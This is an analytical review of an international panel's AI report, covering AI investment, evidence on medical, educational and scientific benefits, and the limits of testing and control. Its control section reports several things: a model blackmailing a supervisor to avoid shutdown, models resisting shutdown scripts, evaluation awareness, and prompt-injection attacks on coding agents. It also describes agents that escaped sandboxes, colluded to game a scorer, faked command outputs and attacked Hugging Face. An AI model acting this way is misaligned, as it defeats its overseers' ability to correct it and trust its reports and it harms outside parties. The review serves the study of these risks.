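Investors and customers have committed large sums because they expect AI to keep improving. According to the Panel, capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle was about $150 billion in 2023 and is projected to reach $770 billion in 2026. In the first quarter of 2026 the annual rate was about $650 billion, so the projection assumes a further rise. Some of the money pays for ordinary cloud services.

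The revenue of five AI developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral AI and Z.ai) grew from about $2 billion in 2023 to $73 billion. Anthropic accounted for $47 billion of this and OpenAI for $25 billion. These are annualised figures, which project recent sales over a full year. Growth has been speeding up. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

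Revenue is better evidence than spending, since customers pay for what a model can do today. The 2026 spending is more than ten times the developers' revenue. This comparison is rough, because the $73 billion excludes what cloud companies earn from AI, but the investment clearly depends on much more growth. So far, forecasters have underestimated revenue. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd notes that it had reached $100 billion by July.

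### The Panel's forecast and Bengio's scenarios

The Panel outlines three stages of future development. In the short term, it expects larger foundation models, wide use of reasoning models, and early agents that handle real tasks. In the medium term, it expects networks of agents, AI combined with robotics, and "world models", which learn how the world works well enough to simulate what might happen next. The long-term stage includes agents that organise and improve themselves, and an "exponential acceleration of the technology".

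The Panel attaches no dates or probabilities to these stages, so nobody can prove the forecast wrong. Much of the short-term stage had arrived by July. The medium-term stage also includes mature tools for understanding models and "established governance frameworks", which will not come from technical progress alone. The Panel names one obstacle, a "double shortage" of energy and good data.

Bengio's answers at the launch, where he described three scenarios, were more useful to a government. In the first, progress levels off. He said some researchers think it already has, but he sees no evidence of that. In the second, the current exponential trend continues. In the third, AI takes over more and more of AI research until it can match the best human researchers. Companies could then run millions of copies, which would design a better model, which would then design the next. Bengio said some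 people in the industry think this could be 18 months to two years away.

The Panel's evidence for the third scenario is thin. It says developers "are reportedly using AI to generate 75% of their new code", but its only source is an April 2026 blog post by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. It also cites RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. AI agents beat human researchers on tasks that took up to two hours, but the agents' success rates fell on eight-hour tasks. The models have improved since.

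AI can write a large share of the code without doing the same share of the research. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI makes that half eight times faster, their work as a whole goes only about 1.8 times faster, because the other half takes as long as before. Even instant coding would only double their speed. Kwa made a more flexible estimate from Anthropic's report of an eightfold rise in its code. In one version, published by METR (2026) in July, researchers became 2.3 to 2.7 times as productive. The true figure would be lower if AI writes wordier or less useful code, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

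Better evidence came in November, after a METR team had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The team saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further within a year.

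The estimate is imprecise, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 times when the team includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

Anthropic's policy sets the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" at about twice the earlier pace. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company already has, though she did not work on the METR study or see the redacted parts. Bengio's third scenario therefore looks more likely than it did in July. But people still direct the research at Anthropic, and a doubling of speed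 at one company is far from AI that designs its successors alone.

### Results since July

The Panel's benchmark figures were out of date within weeks. Todd reports that the best FrontierMath score had reached 94% by September. He had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most people expected.

AI has also solved problems that had no known answer. Todd notes that in September OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for a result of this kind was about 2054. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years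 ago even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have agreed that it would be time to panic if an AI solved such a problem. These results are stronger evidence than any score in the Panel's report, because the models could not have memorised proofs that did not yet exist.

Progress was still slower than the most aggressive forecasts. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that real progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario's. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July.

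Ordinary work has changed much less than mathematics. By Todd's figures, people used AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters had expected. But as of October 2026 he saw no large effect on GDP or employment, as he and most other forecasters had predicted.

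## What benefits does the report find, and how good is the evidence?

The Panel finds that AI has brought the clearest benefits where developers built it for one task and people could act on the result. Software that spots eye disease in a photograph, for example, helps only a patient who can then see an eye doctor. The Panel writes that "access alone does not equal benefit" and applies the same reasoning to schools. About a third of teachers used AI in 2024. The others most often said they lacked the knowledge and skills, so more software alone would probably not have helped them much.

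The underlying studies mostly support this general claim, but they support some of the Panel's specific sentences less well. A few of those sentences cite sources on other subjects.

### Eye screening in India

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, is a leading cause of blindness in India. Aravind Eye Hospitals, working with Google and Verily, uses software that grades photographs of the retina and refers patients with at least moderate disease. The Panel writes that AI has helped screen over 600,000 people in India, "saving thousands of at-risk patients from preventable blindness" because a care network was already in place to treat them.

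The main source is *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly sampled photographs about once a quarter from 2019 to mid-2023, covering 4,537 patients at 45 sites. Three American eye specialists graded each photograph, and the researchers compared the software's grades with theirs. Among readable photographs, the software identified 97.0% of the severe cases and correctly ruled out severe disease in 96.4% of the others. It graded the four severe cases it missed as moderate, so those patients would still have been referred.

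These are good results from ordinary clinics, but they have limits. Only about half of the patients the software graded as severe had severe disease, which means extra work for busy specialists. The software could not grade 21% of the photographs overall and nearly a third of those from patients over 60. The researchers also kept only photographs on which all three specialists agreed, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

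The study does not show that the programme saved anyone's sight. Brant and colleagues estimate that at least 22,200 patients with severe disease have been referred, but they did not count how many turned up or had treatment, and had no comparison group. At some sites an eye doctor reviewed every patient anyway, so doctors would have found some of the disease without the software. The Panel's "thousands" is a plausible inference, because half of untreated eyes with the most advanced disease go blind within five years.

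A comparison in Thailand gives better evidence that the software can improve screening. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) tested an algorithm from the same family on 25,326 images from the national screening programme. The algorithm caught 97% of the cases that needed a referral, compared with 74% for the programme's human graders, but gave slightly more false alarms.

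Other products may do much worse. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a test of seven algorithms on the same images from American veterans. The algorithms caught between 51% and 86% of the disease, and most did no better than human graders. A health ministry therefore can't assume that the software on offer will match Aravind's results in the state of Tamil Nadu.

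### Clinical support in Rwanda and Kenya

The evidence from Africa concerns AI that advises health workers while they treat patients. The Panel writes that health workers in Rwanda "responded positively" to such a tool, which translated to and from Kinyarwanda. It also writes that later studies in Kenya "demonstrated improved outcomes" from similar support in English. The Panel gives no sample size, comparison group or effect size for either country.

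The Rwandan source is a 2025 workshop paper on a chatbot for community health workers. The workers' approval matters because they will ignore a tool they dislike, but it doesn't show that patients received better care. For Kenya, the Panel refers to "studies" but cites only one preprint, from May 2026. Its title mentions "learning effects", so the improved outcomes may be better decisions by clinicians rather than healthier patients. Its first author, B. A. Mateen, appears to be the Panel member Bilal Mateen. Both projects are worth following, but the Panel's two clauses don't give enough detail to guide a purchase.

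### A 93% score from 30 cases

The Panel's weakest health example is an unnamed AI assistant in "a national digital health application". The Panel says it was 93% accurate on "first-line patient triage", while "a comparable foreign solution" scored 85%. The cited source is a trade notice in Scientific Computing World, *SberHealth’s GigaChat-powered AI health assistant displays high diagnostic accuracy in tests*, which attributes the figures to Sber, the Russian group that owns the product.

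Salmon (2025), in *GigaChat AI assistant achieves 93% accuracy in medical diagnoses*, reports that the assistant correctly diagnosed 28 of 30 cases in conversations with simulated patients. The cases were picked at random from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. AIRI, the Russian institute that ran the test, had also helped develop the assistant. Its researchers called the experiment exploratory and proposed a larger sample.

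The test measured whether the assistant could reach a final diagnosis in published cases, several of them involving rare diseases. It did not measure triage, which is sorting patients by how urgently they need care. A tool could do very well on the test and still send home too many people with ordinary chest pain.

The comparison with the foreign system doesn't hold up either. That system is almost certainly Microsoft's MAI-DxO, and AIRI modelled its test on Microsoft's. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) reports that MAI-DxO reached 85.5% on 304 cases from the same journal, so different testers evaluated the two systems on different sets of cases. On 30 cases, the gap between 93% and 85% amounts to two or three diagnoses. A standard 95% confidence interval for 28 out of 30 runs from about 79% to 98%, which includes Microsoft's score.

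There is no public evidence that Andrei Neznamov, the Panel member from Sberbank, had anything to do with the sentence, but the Panel should have named the product and its owner or left the example out.

### Maths practice in Türkiye

The Panel's education case is a randomised trial, so it is much better evidence of cause and effect than the Indian study. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports on nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The researchers assigned about fifty classes to three groups. One practised with textbooks and notes, another with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, and the third with a guided tutor built on the same model. The researchers gave the guided tutor the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, and told it to offer hints without giving away the answer.

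Each class had four 90-minute sessions. In each one, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised with whatever help their group had, then sat a closed-book exam on similar problems. The following scores, out of 100, come from regression estimates in the preprint *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

| Group | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
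| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guided tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The increases the Panel reports, 48% for the plain chatbot and 127% for the guided tutor, are in practice scores. On the exam, the plain-chatbot group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, which never had AI, a figure the Panel leaves out. The guided-tutor group did about as well as the textbook group, so its much higher practice scores didn't mean its pupils had learned more.

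The harm from the plain chatbot more likely came from pupils asking for solutions instead of working them out than from its wrong answers. When Bastani and colleagues asked it for the answer to each practice problem, it was right only 51% of the time, but they found little sign that pupils did worse in the exam on the kinds of problem where its reasoning had failed most often. If pupils were harmed by skipping the work, a more accurate chatbot would not prevent the harm. Pupils also judged their own progress poorly. Those with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the guided tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had.

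The Panel describes most of this correctly, but it presents the trial under the heading of "durable learning" and writes that the plain-chatbot group did worse "when later assessed". The pupils took each exam in the same session as the practice, so the trial did not measure what they remembered a month later. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, says in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) that they tested "one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering" and that long-term learning needs much more study.

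A better tutor might help students learn more. The Panel also cites a trial by Kestin and colleagues (2025), whose title says that AI tutoring outperformed active learning in class. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* (2026), a study of AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students, concludes that the value of such mentoring may depend less on the model than on the teaching design and rules around it. Even Microsoft, which sells AI to schools, warns in *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) that general chatbots without teaching safeguards can harm critical thinking.

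The Panel cites a worse source for its broader claim about teaching. It writes that pupils gained from AI tools when the tools were "human-centred and pedagogically driven" and teachers were well prepared. The source is a 2017 study of One Laptop per Child, a programme that gave children cheap laptops years before schools had AI chatbots. The study could help show whether access to technology is enough, but it can't show that AI teaching tools work.

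### Early aid against hunger

In agriculture, the Panel's main example is *anticipatory action*, or sending aid before a crisis. Forecasters combine weather data, satellite images and crop reports. When the forecast passes an agreed threshold, an aid agency sends cash or food, before families have to skip meals or sell their animals. The Panel writes that evidence from 12 countries suggests such aid can help people eat more meals and a more varied diet.

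That sentence has no citation of its own. The most likely source is a World Food Programme review of its work from 2015 to 2024, which is in the Panel's reference list but isn't cited in the text. The Panel doesn't name the countries, give the number of households or say whom the researchers compared them with.

Even a very good study of early aid would not show whether AI helped. Families eat better because the money arrives in time, and an agency can trigger payments using an ordinary rainfall forecast. To show that AI helped, researchers would need to compare aid triggered by AI forecasts with aid triggered by older methods, and find that the AI-triggered aid arrived earlier or reached the right places more often. The Panel cites no such comparison. It does claim that automated monitoring can cut reporting times from weeks or months to hours. That would be more directly a benefit of AI,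 but faster reports help only if someone releases the money.

### Proteins, papers and laboratories

AlphaFold is probably the best-known success of AI in science. The Panel writes that it has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, that over 3 million researchers use them, and that it has accelerated drug design and vaccine development. The two figures show large output and demand, but the Panel offers no comparison to show how much sooner any drug arrived. Knowing a protein's shape helps chemists design a molecule that fits it, but the molecule must still pass years of safety and clinical trials.

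The evidence on literature screening is narrower. When scientists review all the research on a question, they first have to read thousands of abstracts to decide which studies are relevant. The Panel writes that AI can cut this work by roughly 60% "in some settings", so a team with 5,000 abstracts would read about 2,000. Its source is a 2024 article in the *Journal of Dentistry*, and the cautious wording is appropriate for a result from one field. But the Panel doesn't say how many relevant studies the AI missed, and a review that misses an important trial may reach the wrong conclusion.

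In self-driving laboratories, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. The tenfold gain is in data rather than discoveries, despite the wording of the Panel's summary, and experiments are only one part of discovery. If they take four months of a ten-month project, making them ten times faster shortens the project to 6.4 months. The cited paper's title also attributes the increase in data to a "flow-driven" method, so part of the gain may come from the way chemicals move through the apparatus rather than from AI.

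The strongest new evidence for AI in science since July is that it has solved open problems in mathematics, a field this chapter of the Panel's report doesn't cover. A proof is a finished discovery, unlike a predicted protein or a batch of laboratory data, which is only a step towards one. General-purpose models produced many of these proofs, which weakens the case for the Panel's emphasis on task-specific tools, at least in fields where people can check the answer.

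### Why narrow medical tools are easier to govern

The Panel argues that task-specific AI is easier to govern than general-purpose AI where mistakes can cause serious harm. A retinopathy tool, for example, takes one kind of image and gives one kind of answer, so specialists can grade the same images, count the tool's errors and repeat the check every few months, as Aravind's partners did. A regulator can then approve the tool for that use alone. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared its first such device in 2018.

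Buyers can also compare rival products on the same images. Ophthalmology Breaking News (2025) describes a platform that does this for Britain's National Health Service, independently of the companies and across different groups of patients.

No one can test a general chatbot in the same way. A user may ask about a rash, a drug dose or a child's fever and leave out the most important symptom, and the answer may change after the next update. An average score would be a poor guide to the risk in any one conversation. The Panel therefore considers general-purpose AI better suited to paperwork than to diagnosis. It calls for guardrails against "inadvertent clinical use", because one in four chatbot conversations reportedly touches on health or wellness. That figure seems to come from a study of a single chatbot, and "wellness" can include questions about diet or exercise. The share of people seeking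 a diagnosis is probably much smaller, but it would still be a very large number of people because over a billion use chatbots every week.

The argument is sound, but the Panel supports it poorly. It cites only a 2019 review of the politics of digital farming for the claim that task-specific AI is easier to govern. One of its two sources for the claim that diagnostic tools fit existing regulation is a trial of AI meant to improve health workers' well-being.

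AI tools that are easier to govern are not necessarily more accurate. Microsoft's MAI-DxO runs on general-purpose models. Nori and colleagues found that one such model, OpenAI's o3, reached 78.6% accuracy on their cases on its own. In one setting, MAI-DxO raised this only to 79.9%, but it cut the estimated cost of visits and tests from $7,850 to $2,397 per case. The two tutors in Türkiye also shared one model and differed only in their instructions. A developer can therefore turn a general model into a fairly narrow tool, and regulators could approve that tool for a stated use.

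But approved tools still need to be studied after release. Brant and colleagues believe they did the first large study of how an approved eye-disease AI performed in use, seven years after the first such tool was cleared in the US. Narrow tools are easier to check, but someone still has to fund the checks and publish the results.

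## Why does the panel say AI cannot yet be reliably tested or controlled?

General-purpose models are much harder to check than a tool that grades photographs of eyes. The Panel argues that today's tests do not reliably show what such a model can do or how it will behave, and that nobody has a proven method for controlling a highly autonomous system. At the launch, according to the United Nations transcript, Bengio said there were "no known technical guarantees" that AI would follow instructions, norms or laws. The evidence for the Panel's claim about testing is strong, but in July there was less evidence for its claim about control than its wording suggests. More has appeared since.

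### Who designs the tests

Developers know far more about their models than anyone else, and they design most of the safety tests. Some laws require them to disclose certain facts, but government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. The Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which undergo independent assessment to a common standard, and finds no comparable standard for frontier models. Drug companies also run many of their own trials, but a regulator can demand the data and refuse approval.

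### Leaked answers and easy tests

Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which may include a test's questions and answers. A model can then repeat a memorised answer but fail on a similar question with different numbers. Test designers increasingly keep their questions private to prevent this, but then outsiders can't judge whether the questions are good.

Tests also become so easy that they no longer distinguish between strong models. On GPQA Diamond, one of the three benchmarks the Panel uses to show how fast AI is improving, even a far better model could gain only about five points.

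### Deception and the shutdown experiments

A model may also mislead its testers. The Panel defines deception as systematically misleading people or other AI agents about the system's knowledge, plans or capabilities. It writes that AI systems in laboratories have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. In a related passage on models "lying and cheating" to avoid shutdown, it cites only a 2024 survey. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines two later experiments, neither of which is in the Panel's reference list.

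In the first experiment, researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 4 fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

In the second experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked 13 models to solve a series of maths problems. The models had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would start a script to shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

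Thorstad finds that result unsurprising, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think the shutdown was more than an interruption. How the models behaved when the researchers told them to comply is better evidence. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance also fell to 2% once the researchers added that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. The Panel's sentence about violated instructions is therefore true, but almost all the support for it in this experiment comes from one model.

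A Google DeepMind team later told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, which was to keep asking for the next problem, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team explained that a more capable system would replace them. A model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted more after learning that, so unclear instructions seem a better explanation. Thorstad adds that a single task with no harm at stake is weak evidence about a catastrophe. Still, a system that stops only when the request is carefully worded is a problem whatever the cause, because an operator in an emergency may not have time to find the right wording.

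### Models that notice they are being tested

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, could distort results in several ways. A model might hide a dangerous skill, either on instruction or on its own, or behave better than it would in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model might also behave worse if it recognizes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

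The Panel cites a 2025 study by Joe Needham and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 transcripts and asked which came from tests. Li and colleagues improved the method and repeated the exercise with 12 models, most of them newer, and 746 transcripts. Both teams scored the models on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that, given one transcript from a test and one from real use, a model rates the test transcript as more likely to come from a test 89% of the time.

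| Study | Models | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Needham and colleagues (2025) | 9 | Up to 0.83 overall, and up to 0.95 on agents' tasks |
| Li and colleagues | 12 | 0.76 to 0.89 |

In the newer study, the latest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's earlier ones. The choice of transcripts explains part of the scores, because models rated real conversations written by Claude as less test-like than those written by other models. The scores stayed well above chance after Li and colleagues corrected for this.

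These studies measure how well models can recognize a test when asked directly. In ordinary tests, models mention suspecting one much less often. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of models that control robots, examined models' written reasoning on hazardous tasks. The models expressed suspicion of a test in 19% of cases with a single exchange and in 6% of cases where they controlled the robot step by step. Most of these suspicions came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. But suspicion did not affect outcomes consistently. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, but still carried out the instruction.

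*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that counting how often models write that they suspect a test gives only a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The paper also describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal awareness of being tested, and the model then misbehaved more often in some staged scenarios. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises past research in which the effect of changing this awareness on behaviour varies in size and direction between models. Adding or removing written suspicion has at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

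Models can clearly recognise many tests, but evaluators cannot correct all the results in the same way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess how well a frontier model's behaviour matched its developer's intentions, because the model so often said it was being tested. The Panel goes further, writing that models are increasingly able to produce misleading results "that would favour their continued operation", but none of these studies shows a model changing its behaviour to stay in use.

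### Better tests and their limits

The Panel lists three responses to these problems. The first is to replace fixed questions with live environments in which a model must carry out a task, such as repairing a program that the testers then run. Such tests are harder to memorise, but they cost much more to build than a set of questions, and few organisations have paid for them. Models may also still recognise that they are being tested, since those studied by Needham and colleagues were best at spotting tests in transcripts of agents carrying out tasks.

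Another response is to look at how a model reaches its answer. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another AI system can read it for signs of trouble. This works only if the text is readable and reflects what drives the answer. METR (2026) found in June that the most advanced models still relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so reading it was likely to work. The monitoring systems companies were using had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied, and models could disable or fool them.

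Researchers can also train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, on the activity inside a model. The classifier might then estimate whether the model is being honest, even if the model's written reasoning is misleading. But this requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside evaluators of a closed model have only if the developer grants it, so the first problem on the Panel's list applies here too.

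The Panel also wants developers and governments to track models after release, through usage data, incident reports and complaints from users. The European Union will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, and the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain incident databases. Such monitoring comes too late to prevent the first serious accident. It also lacks a common standard for analysing usage data while protecting privacy, and developers cannot see how people use the open-weight models they download.

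### Why agents are a "governance step change"

A person usually reads a chatbot's mistake before anything happens, but an AI agent can send an email, delete a file or spend money before anyone looks. The Panel calls this shift a "governance step change" because most existing oversight assumes that a person reviews the software's output before it takes effect.

Agents increasingly direct other agents, which weakens that assumption further. Suppose a manager approves an agent's plan, and the agent divides the work among twenty others. The manager has not approved any of their individual actions. If one of them destroys a customer's records, the customer might blame the manager, the manager's employer, the company that built the model or the supplier of the software the agent was using. The Panel writes that current institutions do not fit systems that can cause harm "without an identifiable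 human in the loop", and that liability rules need to take account of who had operational control.

The Panel finds that nobody has turned human oversight, the usual safeguard, into a measurable requirement. Such a requirement might state how quickly a person must be able to stop an agent, which actions must be reversible and who is responsible for the result. Adding a reviewer at the end of the process, or at every step, does not automatically improve the outcome. Someone who has to approve hundreds of steps a day will probably stop reading them. The Panel would rather assign people to decisions that are highly uncertain, depend on context, involve ethical judgement or have no automatic check. Reporting from the Geneva meeting, The Stack (2026) wrote that agents were turning human review into "security theatre", which is a stronger claim than the Panel makes.

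The Panel argues that testing must change to cover the whole system that people will use, including its tools, surroundings and users. It also warns that tests of single agents cannot detect the risks that arise when many agents interact.

Agents can also be attacked through prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The Panel writes that attackers tricked widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. The attackers were researchers, who built 314 test attacks for *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) and tried them on two popular coding assistants, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. The success rate ranged from 41% to 84% depending on the set-up, and the Panel gives only the highest figure.

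Liu and colleagues also set the assistants to run commands without asking permission, a condition the Panel leaves out. They argue that many programmers work this way, which makes the test relevant to ordinary use. But an agent that asks first gives its user a chance to stop the attack, and the models in the study date from 2025. The 84% figure shows how vulnerable these products were in one configuration, but it does not measure how often criminals succeed.

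### What Mythos found

The Panel's evidence on cyberattacks is a case study of frontier models, mainly Anthropic's Mythos. Within a few weeks of testing, these models found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. One flaw in the operating system OpenBSD was 27 years old. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated tools had run the code containing it five million times without detecting it.

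The Panel also cites CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which an agent must reproduce a known flaw. The best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year. The Panel also reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The Panel calls this a 1,000% surge, but by these figures, the increase was at least 1,300%.

The Mozilla figure is the most convincing because an outside organisation confirmed the bugs by fixing them. Finding the bugs also helped defenders, since criminals can no longer use them against people who update their browsers. The same skill would help an attacker who found the flaws first, so developers have limited such models to selected organisations. The US government has since become involved in decisions about access to Mythos too.

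### A biological risk the Panel cannot size

The Panel is much less certain about biological weapons. It writes that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to develop and use dangerous biological agents, but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. It cites no study for either claim.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) had reported a large trial on the question in February. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned half to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus the best AI models of mid-2025, with some of the safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus.

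Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. But with only nine successes in total, the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The 95% confidence interval ranges from AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

The other results slightly favour AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and usually got further before failing. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty range includes no benefit. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

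Novices gained less in the trial than models' high scores on written biology tests had suggested, which is a reason not to judge the danger from benchmarks alone. The trial doesn't show how much AI would help a trained biologist, and models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025. The Panel was right to list the size of the risk as unknown, but citing the trial would have better informed governments.

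### Forty types of rule and little evidence that they work

The Panel counts more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from binding laws and technical standards to ethics codes and voluntary promises. Most operate within companies, and few include any measure of whether they reduce harm. Some have no measurement, while others count only inputs. For example, a company might report how many employees took a safety course but not whether its products became safer.

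The figure of 40 is of limited use because it counts kinds of measure, not how many organisations use each one. More importantly, the evidence on what works "remains thin", so a government that copies another country's rules may be copying something that has no effect. The Panel warns that governance without measurement could become symbolic.

Risk thresholds are the clearest example of control by companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written a policy on dangerous capabilities, and leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed their own thresholds. These policies have had an effect and are better than having no threshold. But the same company writes the threshold, runs the test, interprets the result and loses money if the model fails. The Panel notes that there is no standard evaluation or outside verification to check the company's decision.

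### What has happened since July

The Hugging Face break-in began within days of the Panel's report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. The agents were working on hacking exercises at OpenAI, each in its own sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the others. One agent concluded that it could not solve its task legitimately, and on 8 July it set up a message board that the others could reach. About 1,200 agents used the board to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

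The most common reason for joining in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They had already found a way to get the answers but expected the scorer to reject obvious cheating. More than 7% of the transcripts contained false records of what a command had produced. The investigators found that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and that the false records they saw were crude and easy to notice.

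The attack is much stronger evidence for the Panel's warnings than the shutdown experiments. It started inside a test but hit a real company that had no part in the test. It also supports the claim that tests of single agents miss what groups do, because the agents shared methods that few of them would have found alone. However, Greenblatt describes "sacrificial" agents that deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the rest, which does not fit the picture of AI systems fighting to survive.

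The inquiry had a narrow scope. Three investigators spent six days in total at OpenAI, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. They looked mostly at one week of activity, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded how well its safeguards had worked. OpenAI has said agents were using such message boards in training from May, about two months before the break-in.

The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of cases of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies before this incident and now wants independent investigations of the worst. According to METR, Anthropic has also reported cases in which agents escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. In June, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have done so, a description that fits the Hugging Face agents well.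 Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

The break-in began during a test and mainly involved an internal OpenAI model, so the post-release monitoring the Panel recommends would have missed it. Companies would also need to monitor unreleased models.

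## What does the report say about harm to people, public debate and rights?

Much of the harm the Panel describes can happen while people remain in control of AI. People use AI to make sexual images of children and to invent news reports, and companies sell chatbots that flatter users in distress. The evidence of harm to individuals is fairly strong, but there is much weaker evidence that AI has damaged public debate as a whole or decided an election. The Panel does not always make this difference clear.

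### Three kinds of damage to public debate

The Panel uses the term *epistemic erosion* for a society's gradual loss of the ability to tell true from false. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, found an example when it tested popular chatbots. Abdiaziz Ahmed (2026) writes in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but that most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even their own. So a voter who asks a chatbot whether a picture is real may well get the wrong answer.

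The *liar's dividend* is the advantage dishonest people gain from the mere existence of deepfakes. A politician caught on a genuine recording can call it a fake, and some voters will believe the claim. Walker (2026) reported in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that, ahead of the American midterm elections in November, experts worried voters would start to doubt what was real as well as fall for fakes.

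*Synthetic consensus* is AI-generated content that makes it look as if many people agree when they do not. For example, when a ministry asks for comments on a new mine, the mining company could send 10,000 letters, each in a different voice. Officials would find these much harder to spot than identical letters. The Panel warns that AI agents could run such campaigns continuously by joining online communities. OpenAI reported a related operation in October, in which Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to create seven imaginary reporters and tried to place almost 100 invented stories in news outlets. A researcher quoted by Abdiaziz Ahmed says legitimate outlets published such work.

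These examples show that people attempt such deception, but not how much it changes a society. The Panel's source for epistemic erosion is a law article from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so it can support the definition but can't show that chatbots are causing the damage. The Panel itself says that scientists poorly understand how individual conversations lead to effects on society. Ressa was more certain at the launch, where she said that democracy depends on a shared reality, that lies are destroying it, and that this was "not speculation", according to the United Nations transcript.

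### What the persuasion experiments measured

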